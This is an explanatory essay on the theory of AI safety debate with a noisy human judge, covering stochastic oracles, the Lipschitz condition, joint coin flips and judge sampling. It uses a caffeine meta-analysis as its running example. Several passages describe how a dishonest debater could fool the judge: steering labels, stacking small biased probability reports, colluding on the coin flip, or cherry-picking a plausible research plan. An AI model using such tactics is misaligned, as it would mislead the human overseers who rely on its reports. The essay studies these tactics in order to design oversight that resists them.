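# AI safety debate with a noisy human judge: stochastic oracles and claims about probabilities

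## Debate with a judge whose answers vary

AI safety debate is a method for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser equally.

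"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two systems answering a question about where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the two systems chose to dispute, not the full list of considerations, such as beaches and weather. Debate depends on the empirical claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

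Results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% based on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such improvement.

The tasks that most need this kind of help are long. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out an entire research project in the quantitative social sciences. The agent has to make many decisions that each have several defensible options, and follow unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and code. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a blog post on the theory of debate, gives the example of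 Robert Moses, who gained enormous power in New York by putting a few key phrases in laws he drafted. The legislature passed the laws without knowing how much power they gave him. Lawyers would have to read every line of a law drafted by a language model before anyone could trust it, and during training they would have to do this for each example.

### Human judgement as an oracle

Proving anything about such debates requires a mathematical stand-in for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle, a standard device in complexity theory. An oracle is a black box that takes a question, written as a string of l bits, and returns a one-bit answer in a single step, 1 for yes and 0 for no. It can also represent other outside information, such as search results or a sensor reading. According to Li and colleagues, all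 earlier theoretical work on debate treats human judgement as a black box of this sort.

The task becomes a machine M, a step-by-step procedure that may put questions to the oracle as it goes. On paper M is a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, but a set of instructions in plain language can play the same part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a literature review as their example. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes this plan:

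1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomized controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks.
3. Analyse the remaining studies with a random effects model, which allows the true effect to differ from study to study.
4. Use meta-regression to look for the sources of those differences.

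The plan is M, and its input is the existing literature. Much of the work is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement, so M sends that question to the oracle.

M writes one bit at each step, and the T bits it has written after T steps are its transcript. The last bit is its output, which is 1 if the review concludes that caffeine helps and 0 if it does not. For a language model that follows the plan, the transcript is the text it produces along the way.

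Each bit depends only on the earlier bits that M reads when it computes that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write I(t) for the positions of these earlier bits at step t. At an ordinary step, M reads only a few bits, however long the computation is. A step that records an oracle's answer depends on the whole question, which can be up to l bits long. In the review, those bits would hold the description of one study and the question about its flaws. A judge checking that step can therefore ignore the rest of the transcript.

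A debater queries the oracle by predicting what a person would say, using knowledge it picked up in training, whereas the judge's queries go to an actual person. A debate therefore needs as many human judgements as the judge makes queries, and the goal is to keep that number small. Without a debate, checking M could take as many as T human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that debaters report their predictions honestly. They do assume that debaters can predict accurately, and they concede that this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

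The model also uses human judgements to define the right answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. A study is flawed if the oracle says it is, and no further fact about the study could show the oracle to be mistaken.

### What an honest debater can count on

Debater A argues that the answer is yes and debater B that it is no. The judge, in the formal model, is a fixed set of rules for reading the debate and deciding which questions to put to people. Two numbers describe how well a protocol works:

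- Completeness c: if the right answer is yes and A follows the prescribed honest strategy, the judge's verdict is yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness s: if the right answer is no and B follows the prescribed honest strategy, the judge's verdict is yes with probability at most s, whatever A does.

A good protocol has a high c and a low s. The definition requires only that c be above 1/2 and s below it, because repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict pushes c toward 1 and s toward 0.

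The term "doubly efficient" refers to added limits on computation. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate before a judge with modest computing time can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. But their debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest side might be able to win only by a brute-force search through every possible solution, which no real system could carry out.

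Doubly efficient debate requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time. In the protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for a fixed oracle, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, little more than it takes to run M once. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of an oracle question and to the size of the input. The number of questions to people must grow more slowly than the input, and ideally not at all. The dishonest debater has no limits. Proving that the honest debater still wins under these conditions would turn the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie into a theorem about computation.

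### The protocol for fixed answers

Suppose first that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A writes out the whole transcript of M. B points to one step it says is wrong and lists the earlier bits that step depends on. The judge reads those bits and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. A wins if the step is right, and otherwise B wins. An honest A always wins, because every step of the true transcript passes the check. If M really outputs 0 but A's transcript ends in 1, at least one bit does not follow from the bits before it, and B can find that bit by running M itself and win. Completeness is therefore 1 and soundness is 0. In the caffeine review, B might say that A wrongly threw out study 14 as flawed, and one rater would read the study to settle the dispute.

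### When 75% of raters call a study flawed

That argument works only if there is a correct answer to whether study 14 is flawed. If instead 75% of qualified raters would call the study flawed and 25% would call it sound, neither answer is a wrong step.

Splits like this are common in the job the example describes. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, looked at 78 trials that had each appeared in more than one systematic review of medical evidence by the organisation Cochrane. Overall ratings differed between reviews for 34 of the trials (43.6%). Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had a new panel rate 50 trials without seeing the original reviewers' ratings. The panel's overall rating matched the original 54% of the time, and agreement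 among its members was 70%.

These ratings have three levels, so they overstate how often people would disagree on a plain yes or no. Some of the disagreement is also avoidable. Yao and colleagues found that the most common cause was reviewers extracting different information from the same article. But in 41% of the disagreements about how a trial generated its random sequence, the reviewers had the same or similar text and still judged it differently, so better excerpts would not have helped.

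Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the fixed oracle with a stochastic one. Each question has a fixed probability of "yes", and each answer is a fresh random draw. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they interpret the draw as picking a random person and asking for their judgement. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), who build on the protocol in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, state that the answers are independent even when the question is repeated. Asking about study 14 a hundred times is like asking a hundred different people once each. Researchers who study disagreement among data labellers use a similar model. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each yes-or-no label as the flip of a biased coin, with a different bias for each item.

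Put this oracle into the fixed-answer protocol and the judge's check no longer separates an honest transcript from a dishonest one.

An honest A can lose this debate. If A simulates M faithfully, it draws an answer for each study at the right odds, so some of its answers will be minority ones. With ten studies that each split 75 to 25, the transcript contains at least one minority answer about 94% of the time. B points to that answer, the judge asks one rater, and the rater sides with B three times out of four.

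A dishonest A does about as well as an honest one. Suppose ten studies found a benefit from caffeine and ten did not, and 75% of raters would call any given one of them "flawed". A labels all ten favourable studies sound and all ten unfavourable ones flawed, which gives it the conclusion it wanted. Plenty of raters would give each individual label, but the whole pattern would come up by chance only about once in 19 million runs. B can challenge any of the ten "sound" labels and win three times out of four. But an honest run would almost certainly contain a minority answer too, and B would beat it just as often. Because the judge checks only one step, it cannot detect that the pattern is dishonest.

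Polling many raters and treating the majority view as the answer restores a single right answer to most questions, but it also replaces M with a different procedure. In the example, the majority rejects all twenty studies and leaves the review with nothing to analyse, whereas a run of the original M would keep five on average. When opinion is split almost evenly, finding the majority can also require a very large poll.

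Irving and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that in a simulation with random steps, a dishonest debater could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the end result is wildly improbable. They considered fixing all the random choices in advance as part of the question, which makes the simulation deterministic, but thought that real systems probably could not learn the resulting game. They also considered letting the honest debater point to a statistic that drifts implausibly, but doubted that one always exists, and they left the question open. In the same paper, they also suggested that when an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters should state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was stated too confidently. The 2023 protocol uses a very similar method as its central step.

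### What it means for M to decide a question

When the oracle is stochastic, M's output is random too. Two runs of the caffeine review on the same literature can reach opposite conclusions because they drew different raters. The theory therefore uses M's acceptance probability, the chance that M outputs "yes" on a given input. M decides a class of questions if that probability is above 2/3 whenever the right answer is yes and below 1/3 whenever it is no. At the start of the debate, A claims that the acceptance probability is at least 2/3, and B disputes this.

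The definition does not cover an input where M outputs yes in half of its runs. If the caffeine review turns out this way, M has not decided the question, and neither debater has a correct answer to defend. This seems right for a review whose conclusion depends on which raters answered the phone, but it means the guarantee does not apply to the most contested questions.

A's intermediate claims also become claims about probabilities. A now asserts that a rater will call study 14 flawed with probability 3/4, rather than that the study is flawed. In general, A states the probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1, given the earlier bits it depends on. Unlike the label "flawed", this probability has one true value, and A can be wrong about it. The two debaters then draw the bit together using A's stated probability, so A cannot choose it. If B thinks the probability is wrong, it can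 stop the debate at that step, and the judge sends study 14 to a sample of human raters. A wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 3/4. Some errors are too small for the sample to reveal, so the guarantee holds only for machines whose acceptance probability barely changes when the individual probabilities change slightly.

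## How small errors in probability add up over many steps

Suppose M accepts only if 100 independent checks all pass, as a lawyer might approve a contract only if every clause is sound. If each check passes with probability 0.989, M accepts with probability 0.989^100, or about 0.33. That is just below 1/3, so the right answer is no.

If A reports 0.996 for every check, the debaters draw each bit using that figure, and the debate reaches "yes" with probability 0.996^100, or about 0.67. This is just above 2/3, so the verdict flips even though no report is off by more than 0.007. B can stop the debate at any of the 100 steps, but the judge then tests only the figure reported at that step. The judge has to distinguish a check that fails 11 times in 1,000 from one that fails 4 times in 1,000. At the true rate of 11 in 1,000, a judge who asks 100 raters will hear no objection a third of the time.

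The errors have such a large effect because a dishonest debater can make them all point the same way. If A's reports were instead off by 0.007 in random directions, the errors would mostly cancel, and the acceptance probability would typically change by about two percentage points.

One remedy is to test for the bias directly by letting B challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds, as Holland and colleagues do. They designed the test to stop a debater from leaking hidden information through small biases, but it also applies here. The smallest bias it can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length, so a window of 100 rounds reveals a bias a tenth as large as a single-round test can. However, the judge has to audit the whole window.

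### The Lipschitz condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues take a different route. They note that changes of order 1/T in the oracle's probabilities can add up to a constant change in the output over T steps, and they restrict their theorem to machines that such changes cannot sway. By Definition 6.1 of the 2023 paper, M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

sup over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

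Here M^O(x) is the output of M on input x when O answers M's questions, z is a question, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value". The right-hand side contains the largest error in any single probability, and the left-hand side is the resulting change in M's acceptance probability. If K is 5 and no probability is off by more than 0.01, the acceptance probability changes by less than 0.05.

The condition is demanding because K has to hold for every input and every alternative oracle, even when every probability moves by the full amount at once in the most harmful directions. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the theorem, relaxes this a little by fixing the input. K then has to hold only for the question under debate, which makes the theorem slightly stronger.

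For machines that meet the condition, a small constant bias in A's reports does little harm. Holland and colleagues calculated that if B is honest and A shifts every report by the same amount, below roughly 1/(2,400K), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of M's true acceptance probability.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify excluding the other machines by arguing that any estimate of how people would answer contains small errors, and that if these can change the result, it is hardly meaningful to carry out the procedure accurately. They compare two statistics on a yes-or-no question put to n people. An error of 0.01 in each person's probability moves the mean by at most 0.01, but it can have a much larger effect on the XOR of the answers, which is 1 if the number of "yes" answers is odd. For example, if 100 people's answers are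 certain and each person is then given a 1% chance of answering wrongly, the XOR comes out wrong about 43% of the time.

### Changing one step at a time

K never has to be much larger than T, however fragile the machine is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this bound, K = O(T), without proof, but the argument is short.

Suppose the probabilities of two oracles O and O′ never differ by more than e. In the first version of the run, O answers every question M asks. In the second, O′ answers at step 1 and O answers at all later steps. In the third, O′ answers at steps 1 and 2, and so on until O′ answers everything. Each version differs from the one before it in a single step, so M behaves identically in both until that step.

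Given everything that happened before that step, M accepts with probability a₁ after a "yes" and a₀ after a "no". If "yes" has probability p, M accepts with probability p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. Replacing p with p′ changes this by (p′ − p)(a₁ − a₀). Since a₁ and a₀ lie between 0 and 1, the change is at most e, and averaging over everything that could have happened earlier does not make it larger. There are at most T such replacements, so the total change is at most T times e. Any K above T therefore satisfies the definition.

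The argument works only if each answer is a fresh draw. If the same rater answered twenty questions in a row, swapping the oracle at one step could also affect what that rater says later.

It also shows when K is much smaller than T. The factor a₁ − a₀ measures how much one answer affects the final result, and in many procedures most answers have little effect. In a large family of rules, called monotone, an extra "yes" never turns acceptance into rejection. Suppose M uses such a rule and asks n questions, each with the same probability p of "yes". The influence of a question is the probability that flipping its answer alone would flip the result. By the Margulis–Russo formula, which *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) proves in a few lines, the sum of the influences equals the rate at which the acceptance probability rises as p rises.

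### Chains, majorities and ties

A few simple machines show how widely K can vary. These examples are worked out from the definition and are not results of the 2023 paper.

If M queries the oracle once and outputs the answer, its acceptance probability is p. An error of e in p changes the acceptance probability by exactly e, so K is about 1.

If M makes n queries, each answered "yes" with probability p, and accepts only if every answer is "yes", the acceptance probability is p^n. Near p = 1, lowering p by a small amount e lowers the acceptance probability by about n times e, so K is about n. In the opening example K is about 61, because raising each probability by 0.011, from 0.989 to 1, raises the acceptance probability by 0.67. K grows as p rises. When the probabilities are equal, any such chain that accepts with probability 2/3 or more has a K of at least 0.82n, which is close to the worst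 case.

Now suppose M takes a majority vote over n independent answers, each "yes" with probability 2/3, which is 1/6 above an even split. When n is large, an error that lowers this probability by well under 1/6 barely changes the result, but an error slightly over 1/6 turns a nearly certain "yes" into a nearly certain "no". An error of about 1/6 can therefore lower the acceptance probability by almost 1, so K is near 6 however large n is.

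When opinion is evenly split, however, one answer decides a majority vote only if the others divide exactly in half, which happens with probability about √(2/(πn)). The influences of all n answers then add up to about √(2n/π), so K grows like the square root of n. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives this figure and shows that no monotone rule has a larger total when each answer is a fair coin flip. At other probabilities the total can be of order n, as *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) notes, and the chain is an example.

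| Machine | K for n = 101 | K for n = 1,001 | K for n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All must pass, each check certain to pass | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
| Majority, each "yes" with probability 2/3 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Majority, each "yes" with probability 1/2 | 8.0 | 25 | 80 |

The theorem covers near ties but not exact ones. With 1,001 answers, a 50.7% chance of "yes" on each is enough for M to accept with probability about 2/3, and K is still about 25. The number of samples the judge needs grows with the square of K, so when K is of order √n, the judge needs on the order of n samples and could simply ask all n people instead.

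Li and colleagues find a similar pattern when answers are fixed and the risk is that some of A's claims are false. Suppose A says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, and the majority decides. If the majority is actually against it, at least a quarter of the papers A listed as supportive must be mislabelled, so B has a good chance of finding one by picking at random. Their sensitivity measure is the inverse of that quarter, 4, whereas it is n under a rule that all n claims must be true. If A says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mislabelled paper overturns the result and B has to check all 50. They conclude that people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on individual pieces of evidence when each piece has to be assessed by fuzzy human judgement.

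### Do real procedures behave like chains?

Developers of AI agents know this arithmetic because it also describes how long tasks fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same formula, in which a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, but raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends that length to about 690 steps.

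Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. The same paper reports that step accuracy varies over a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. The alternative it describes is no more reassuring, because runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which.

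The difference a₁ − a₀ is small at a given step if the procedure can recover from an error there, and near 1 if that error alone would ruin the result. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to sensitivity, and a thousand-step procedure with good recovery can have a smaller K than a chain of twenty steps.

The caffeine review could fall anywhere on this range. If one large trial dominates the analysis, the result depends mostly on the decision whether to include it, so the review behaves much like a single question. If many trials of similar size show a clear benefit, the review behaves like a majority vote with a wide margin. If the plan required a favourable result from every included study, the review would be closer to a chain.

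Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with laws and contracts, where every passage of a very long document has to be correct and a misplaced comma has cost millions. Taken literally, this requirement is an all-must-pass rule, and its K is close to the number of passages if raters can disagree at all. Their argument that fragile procedures are hardly meaningful is convincing for the XOR, which nobody wants to know, but less convincing for a contract, because a client can sensibly want one without a single bad clause. The theorem still covers such a contract, but checking it would take more work than having people read the whole document.

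### Whether anyone could know K in advance

The protocol needs a value for K before the debate begins, because K sets how precisely the judge tests A's figures. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, and the judge asks more people than necessary if it is too high. Setting K slightly above T is always safe but saves no work, because the protocol saves work only when K is much smaller than √T.

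K can be calculated for a rule as simple as a majority vote, but there is no formula for a research plan written in plain language. A designer could test a proposed K by simulating the raters, running the plan many times with different simulated probabilities, and measuring how much the acceptance probability changes. If any shift in the simulated probabilities changed the acceptance probability by more than K times the size of the shift, K would be too low. Finding only shifts that stay within this limit would not prove that K is high enough, because the definition covers every alternative oracle.

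Shortcuts exist for some special cases. *Approximating the Influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (2011) estimates the total influence of a monotone rule from roughly √n evaluations, which a computer could run without asking anyone. But the method treats every answer as a fair coin flip, whereas K depends on the probabilities with which people actually answer, and those probabilities are in dispute.

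The definition is also stricter than the proof needs. The proof applies the condition only to errors smaller than 1/(150K), while the K of 6 for a two-thirds majority comes entirely from errors of about 1/6. With 1,001 voters, M still accepts more than 99.99% of the time after every probability is lowered by 0.1. A designer who knew this could have the judge run a much cruder test than K = 6 requires.

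### Lowering K with redundancy

A designer can also make M more stable by adding redundancy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Their paper, *How to Avoid Debate*, studies how a person could verify the work of a single AI system without an opponent. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For such a computation, one of their protocols needs only on the order of 1/ε human judgements. If the output depends on every answer being right, the person may have to check every answer, so fragility is an obstacle to verification with or without a debate.

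In the chain of 100 checks, K falls from about 61 to about 12 if three raters vote on each check, and to about 7 if five do. These votes mean M makes up to five times as many queries, so the general bound on K rises even though K itself falls.

Even very long chains can need only a few extra votes per step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models vote on each step until one answer led by k votes. In their simplified model with two candidate answers, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the chance that a single vote is right. Raising k by one divides the chance of error by roughly the same factor each time, so k only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per vote, a lead of four gives a million-step task about a 99% chance of finishing without a mistake.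 Their system solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without an error.

Adding votes only where they are needed would take fewer votes overall. In long reasoning tasks, *LEAD* (2026) found that errors concentrate on a few hard steps. If raters' errors are as uneven, extra raters on a few checks would remove most of the actual mistakes. But they would change K little, because its definition allows every probability to change, including those of the easy checks.

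A more serious problem is that a majority vote among human raters turns M into a different procedure, as it did in the caffeine review, whereas each move in the Towers of Hanoi has a right answer for the vote to recover. With three raters per check, the chain's probability of accepting rises from 0.33 to 0.96, although the raters' opinions are the same. The new verdict is better if the 1.1% who objected to each check had misread it, but if they were the few lawyers who spotted a real loophole, the vote has overruled them.

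## The protocol, round by round

The 2023 protocol leaves M as it is and adds no votes. The two debaters carry out a single run of M together in T rounds, one for each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build each round from five moves:

1. A reports the probability that the next bit is 1, given the earlier bits that M reads at this step.
2. A asks a separate copy of B for a number between 0 and 1, and B asks a separate copy of A for another. An honest copy picks its number uniformly at random.
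3. The debaters add the two numbers modulo 1, which means that they subtract 1 if the total reaches 1 or more.
4. The next bit is 1 if the result is at most the reported probability, and 0 otherwise.
5. B either lets the debate continue or aborts it.

If B aborts, the judge tests the probability A has just reported against a sample of human answers. A wins the whole debate if the report is close enough, and otherwise B wins. If B never aborts, the judge reads the last bit of the transcript and gives it as the verdict.

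Most steps of M are mechanical, so the true probability at those steps is exactly 0 or 1. When A reports a probability of 1, every possible sum gives a 1, so the random numbers make no difference. If B aborts at a mechanical step, the judge carries out that one step of M without asking anyone.

### Why A cannot draw the bit alone

If A drew each bit itself, it could still rig the review of twenty studies. It could correctly report 3/4 for every study and then write down whichever labels suited it. B would have nothing to challenge, because every report would pass the judge's test.

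The joint draw prevents this as long as one of the two numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be arranged around a circle, with 1 meeting 0. If B is honest, its number is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. Adding A's number moves B's number around the circle, but the result is still equally likely to fall anywhere. The bit is therefore 1 with exactly the probability A reported, whatever number A's copy gave.

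For example, suppose A reports 0.75 and its copy always answers 0.4. The sum is at most 0.75 when B's number lies between 0 and 0.35 or between 0.6 and 1, and these ranges have a total length of 0.75. Without the subtraction in move 3, only the range from 0 to 0.35 would satisfy this condition, and A could change the odds through its choice of number. The same argument applies if A is honest and B is not.

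The method fails if neither side is honest. If both copies always answer 0, the sum is 0 and every bit comes out as 1. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to debate in general. They argue that debate needs two systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic.

The objection is serious for the coin flip only if the debaters collude. When they compete, a predictable draw hurts one of them, and that debater can make the draw fair by answering at random. The debaters also don't need equal computing power, since the theorem allows the dishonest one unlimited computation. But the honest debater must predict human answers accurately. Without accurate predictions, B can't determine when to abort.

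### Copies that cannot see each other's numbers

If A's copy could hear B's number first, it could choose the bit. Suppose A has reported 0.75 and B's number is 0.71. Answering 0.1 gives a sum of 0.81 and a bit of 0, while answering 0.3 gives a sum of 0.01 (modulo 1) and a bit of 1.

Blum (1981) describes this problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, where a divorced couple in different cities want to toss a coin for the car, but neither trusts the other to report the result. In Blum's solution, Alice picks a secret number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it. Bob guesses a yes-or-no property of the number, and then Alice reveals the number. She can't switch to one that makes his guess wrong, because finding one that fits the scrambled version would mean factoring a 160-digit number. A dishonest debater with unlimited computing power could do that factoring, so Blum's method would not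 support the theorem.

The debate protocol instead uses cross-examination, in which the debaters and the judge can question copies of either debater that cannot communicate with each other. In the 2024 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer using language models can run several copies of the model or, more cheaply, query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context.

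Cross-examination usually makes lying harder because the copies have to give consistent answers. Consistency doesn't help in a coin flip, where an honest debater's copies should give different numbers from one round to the next. The coin flip requires only that neither copy knows the other's number.

The honest copy also needs a real source of randomness. A language model that produces a few numbers too often would not draw uniformly, and an opponent able to predict this bias could exploit it. In the theorem, the judge can't draw the numbers because it has too little time to take part in every round. In practice, an ordinary random number generator that both sides trust would be enough. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, posted code for the computer-checked version of the protocol, which replaces the joint coin flip with a built-in random draw at the odds A reported.

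The built-in draw also closes a gap in the written protocol. There, A records the bit after the two numbers are added, but after an abort the judge tests only the reported probability. Taken literally, this would let A report 0.75 correctly, write down the wrong bit and still pass. The proof assumes that the bit follows from the sum, which is easy to enforce because anyone who has the two numbers and the reported probability can recompute the bit.

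### What happens when B aborts

After an abort, the verdict depends only on whether A's report in that round was accurate, not on the bit the debaters drew or on what happened in other rounds.

The judge can ignore the other rounds because A's report is conditional on the few bits that M reads at that step. For study 14, those bits describe the study, and the true probability for that description is the same whether or not A was honest about studies 1 to 13. If A misreported an earlier study, B could have aborted in that round.

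Ending the debate on this one test also stops B from aborting to escape an unlucky bit. Blum worried that a participant who disliked the result of the coin flip might deny having received it, and proposed a judge who could force both sides to complete the protocol. In the debate, B sees the bit before it decides whether to abort. If aborting only led to a new draw, B could reject every bit it disliked. But B almost certainly loses if it aborts after an accurate report, so an unwelcome bit gives it no reason to abort. In Irving's code, B instead accepts or rejects the probability before the draw. Both orders work because the judge's test doesn't involve the bit.

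B can abort only once, and it can't go back to a round it has let pass. An honest B therefore makes its own estimate of the probability in every round and aborts only if A's report differs from that estimate by more than a set margin.

Human raters give feedback only during training, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the debate should still run when people use the finished system. Users would trust A's output as long as B does not abort. Their safety would then depend on whether B learned to recognise bad reports, including on questions unlike those it trained on.

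### Three rounds of the caffeine review

The numbers in the following rounds are invented. Each decision about a study takes one round here, although a real M would need many steps. A bit of 1 means the review drops the study.

| Study | Question | A's report | Numbers from the two copies | Sum modulo 1 | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Does it have a clear flaw? | 0.10 | 0.47 and 0.88 | 0.35 | 0 |
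| 13 | Did it last less than six weeks? | 1 | 0.92 and 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 14 | Does it have a clear flaw? | 0.75 | 0.58 and 0.71 | 0.29 | 1 |

B also estimates that about 10% of raters would call study 12 flawed, so it raises no dispute and the study stays in. Study 13 lasted four weeks, so the plan excludes it automatically and B has nothing to dispute.

A wants study 14 dropped because it found no benefit from caffeine. B expects only 60% of raters to call the study flawed, so B aborts. The judge then sends the study to a large sample of raters.

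If about 60% of raters call the study flawed, B wins and the verdict on caffeine is "no", although nobody has run the meta-analysis. A's false report did not change the bit, since the sum of 0.29 would also have produced a 1 at the correct figure of 0.60. It would have changed the bit only if the sum had fallen between 0.60 and 0.75. B still wins because the judge tests whether the report is accurate, not whether it changed the bit. A would also lose if 90% of raters called the study flawed, even though A's report would then have understated the case for dropping it.

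If the share is within a small fraction of a percentage point of 75%, A wins and the verdict is "yes". A dishonest B that aborted just to keep study 14 in the review would have given up its chance of winning on a later draw.

### From single bits to the overall claim

A opens by claiming that M's acceptance probability is at least 2/3, which is a claim about all the ways a run of M could go. In each round, A then makes a report that covers only a single bit. The judge tests only these single-bit reports, and nobody has to calculate the acceptance probability.

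Calculating the probability of "yes" directly would mean running the analysis on every possible selection of studies and adding up the probabilities of the selections that lead to "yes". If each of twenty studies can be kept or dropped, there are 2^20 selections, a little over a million. In the debate, A makes only twenty reports about studies, all for the one selection that the draws produce.

The debate needs to follow only one path because the draws are fair. The probability that M writes a particular transcript is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. If every report is correct, the debaters draw every bit at the same odds as M would, so each complete transcript is as likely in the debate as in a real run of M. The last bit is then 1 with exactly M's acceptance probability, so the verdict is "yes" at least two thirds of the time when A's opening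 claim is true and less than a third of the time when the right answer is no.

To do better than that, a dishonest A has to misreport some of the probabilities. B can abort if a misreport is large enough for the judge to detect. Smaller misreports have the same effect as running M with a slightly different oracle, and the Lipschitz condition limits how much this can change the result.

The verdict is therefore one random draw, not a measurement of the acceptance probability. If M reaches "yes" in 70% of its runs, an honest A loses about three debates in ten even if B never finds anything to dispute. Repeating the debate makes such losses rarer.

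### When A proposes the plan

So far, the researcher has written the plan for the review, but in practice people will often want the AI system to write it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case in Theorem 7.2. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and A first proposes a plan and a step-by-step justification for it. Complexity theorists call such a proposal a witness.

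M now first goes through the plan to check that every step and its justification are clearly correct, and then carries out the plan. The debate follows the same rules as before, with A's proposal as an additional input. For example, A might report that 95% of raters would accept the third step of the plan, and B can abort if it expects only 60%.

The bounds on the debaters' time and on the number of human judgements are the same as before, but the bound on A's time excludes the time needed to find a good plan. The sensitivity K can also be higher. The check passes only if every step of the plan is clearly correct, so K grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps that raters have to approve.

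The theorem also requires more of the human raters. If the right answer is yes, some proposal must lead M to accept with probability above 2/3, and if it is no, every proposal must leave that probability below 1/3. For example, if caffeine does not help, there must be no plan that raters would approve step by step and that would usually lead to the conclusion that it does.

That is a demanding requirement in a field where researchers can defend many different choices. A could privately try hundreds of outcome measures and exclusion rules, then propose the combination that favours caffeine, with a respectable justification for each choice. The coin flips don't prevent this, because A picks the plan before the first draw. B can dispute how many raters would accept a step, but it cannot propose its own plan or make A reveal the ones it discarded. If raters would approve every step, A can report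 all the probabilities accurately and still usually win.

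## What the judge samples, and what precision and length cost

When B challenged A's figure for study 14, the judge sent the study to a large sample of raters. The written protocol sets that sample at about 19.9 million answers if K is 1, meaning that an error in the oracle's probabilities never grows by the time it reaches M's verdict. The number grows with the square of K but does not depend on the task's length.

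### Three thresholds

Every threshold in the protocol depends on d, which is 150K rounded up to a whole number. After an abort, the judge draws r = 192 d² ln 100 samples of the disputed bit. If the bit records a human judgement, the judge puts the same question to people r times. B wins if the share of "yes" answers differs from A's report by 1/(4d) or more, and otherwise A wins.

With K = 1, d is 150 and the judge allows a difference of 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If A reported 75% for study 14, A wins only if the share of raters who call the study flawed falls between about 74.83% and 75.17%. With K = 6, the allowed difference shrinks to 1/3,600 and the sample grows to about 716 million answers.

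The debaters also sample, but from their own predictions of what people would say. At each step, an honest debater draws 192 d² ln(100T) predicted answers and averages them. An honest A reports its average. An honest B aborts if its own average differs from A's report by 1/(2d) or more.

B waits for a gap of 1/(2d), twice the 1/(4d) the judge looks for, because both B's average and the judge's can be slightly off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the sample sizes so that each average almost always lands within 1/(8d) of the true probability. If B's average is 1/(2d) from A's report, the true probability is then at least 3/(8d) from the report, and the judge's average is at least 1/(4d) from it, which is just enough for B to win. An honest A is safe because its report and the judge's average both lie within 1/(8d) of the truth, so they differ by less than 1/(4d).

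### Why halving the tolerance quadruples the sample

The average of N independent yes-or-no answers typically differs from the true probability p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). If 75% of raters would call a study flawed, the average of 100 answers is typically off by 4.3 percentage points, and the average of 400 by 2.2. Because N is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many answers.

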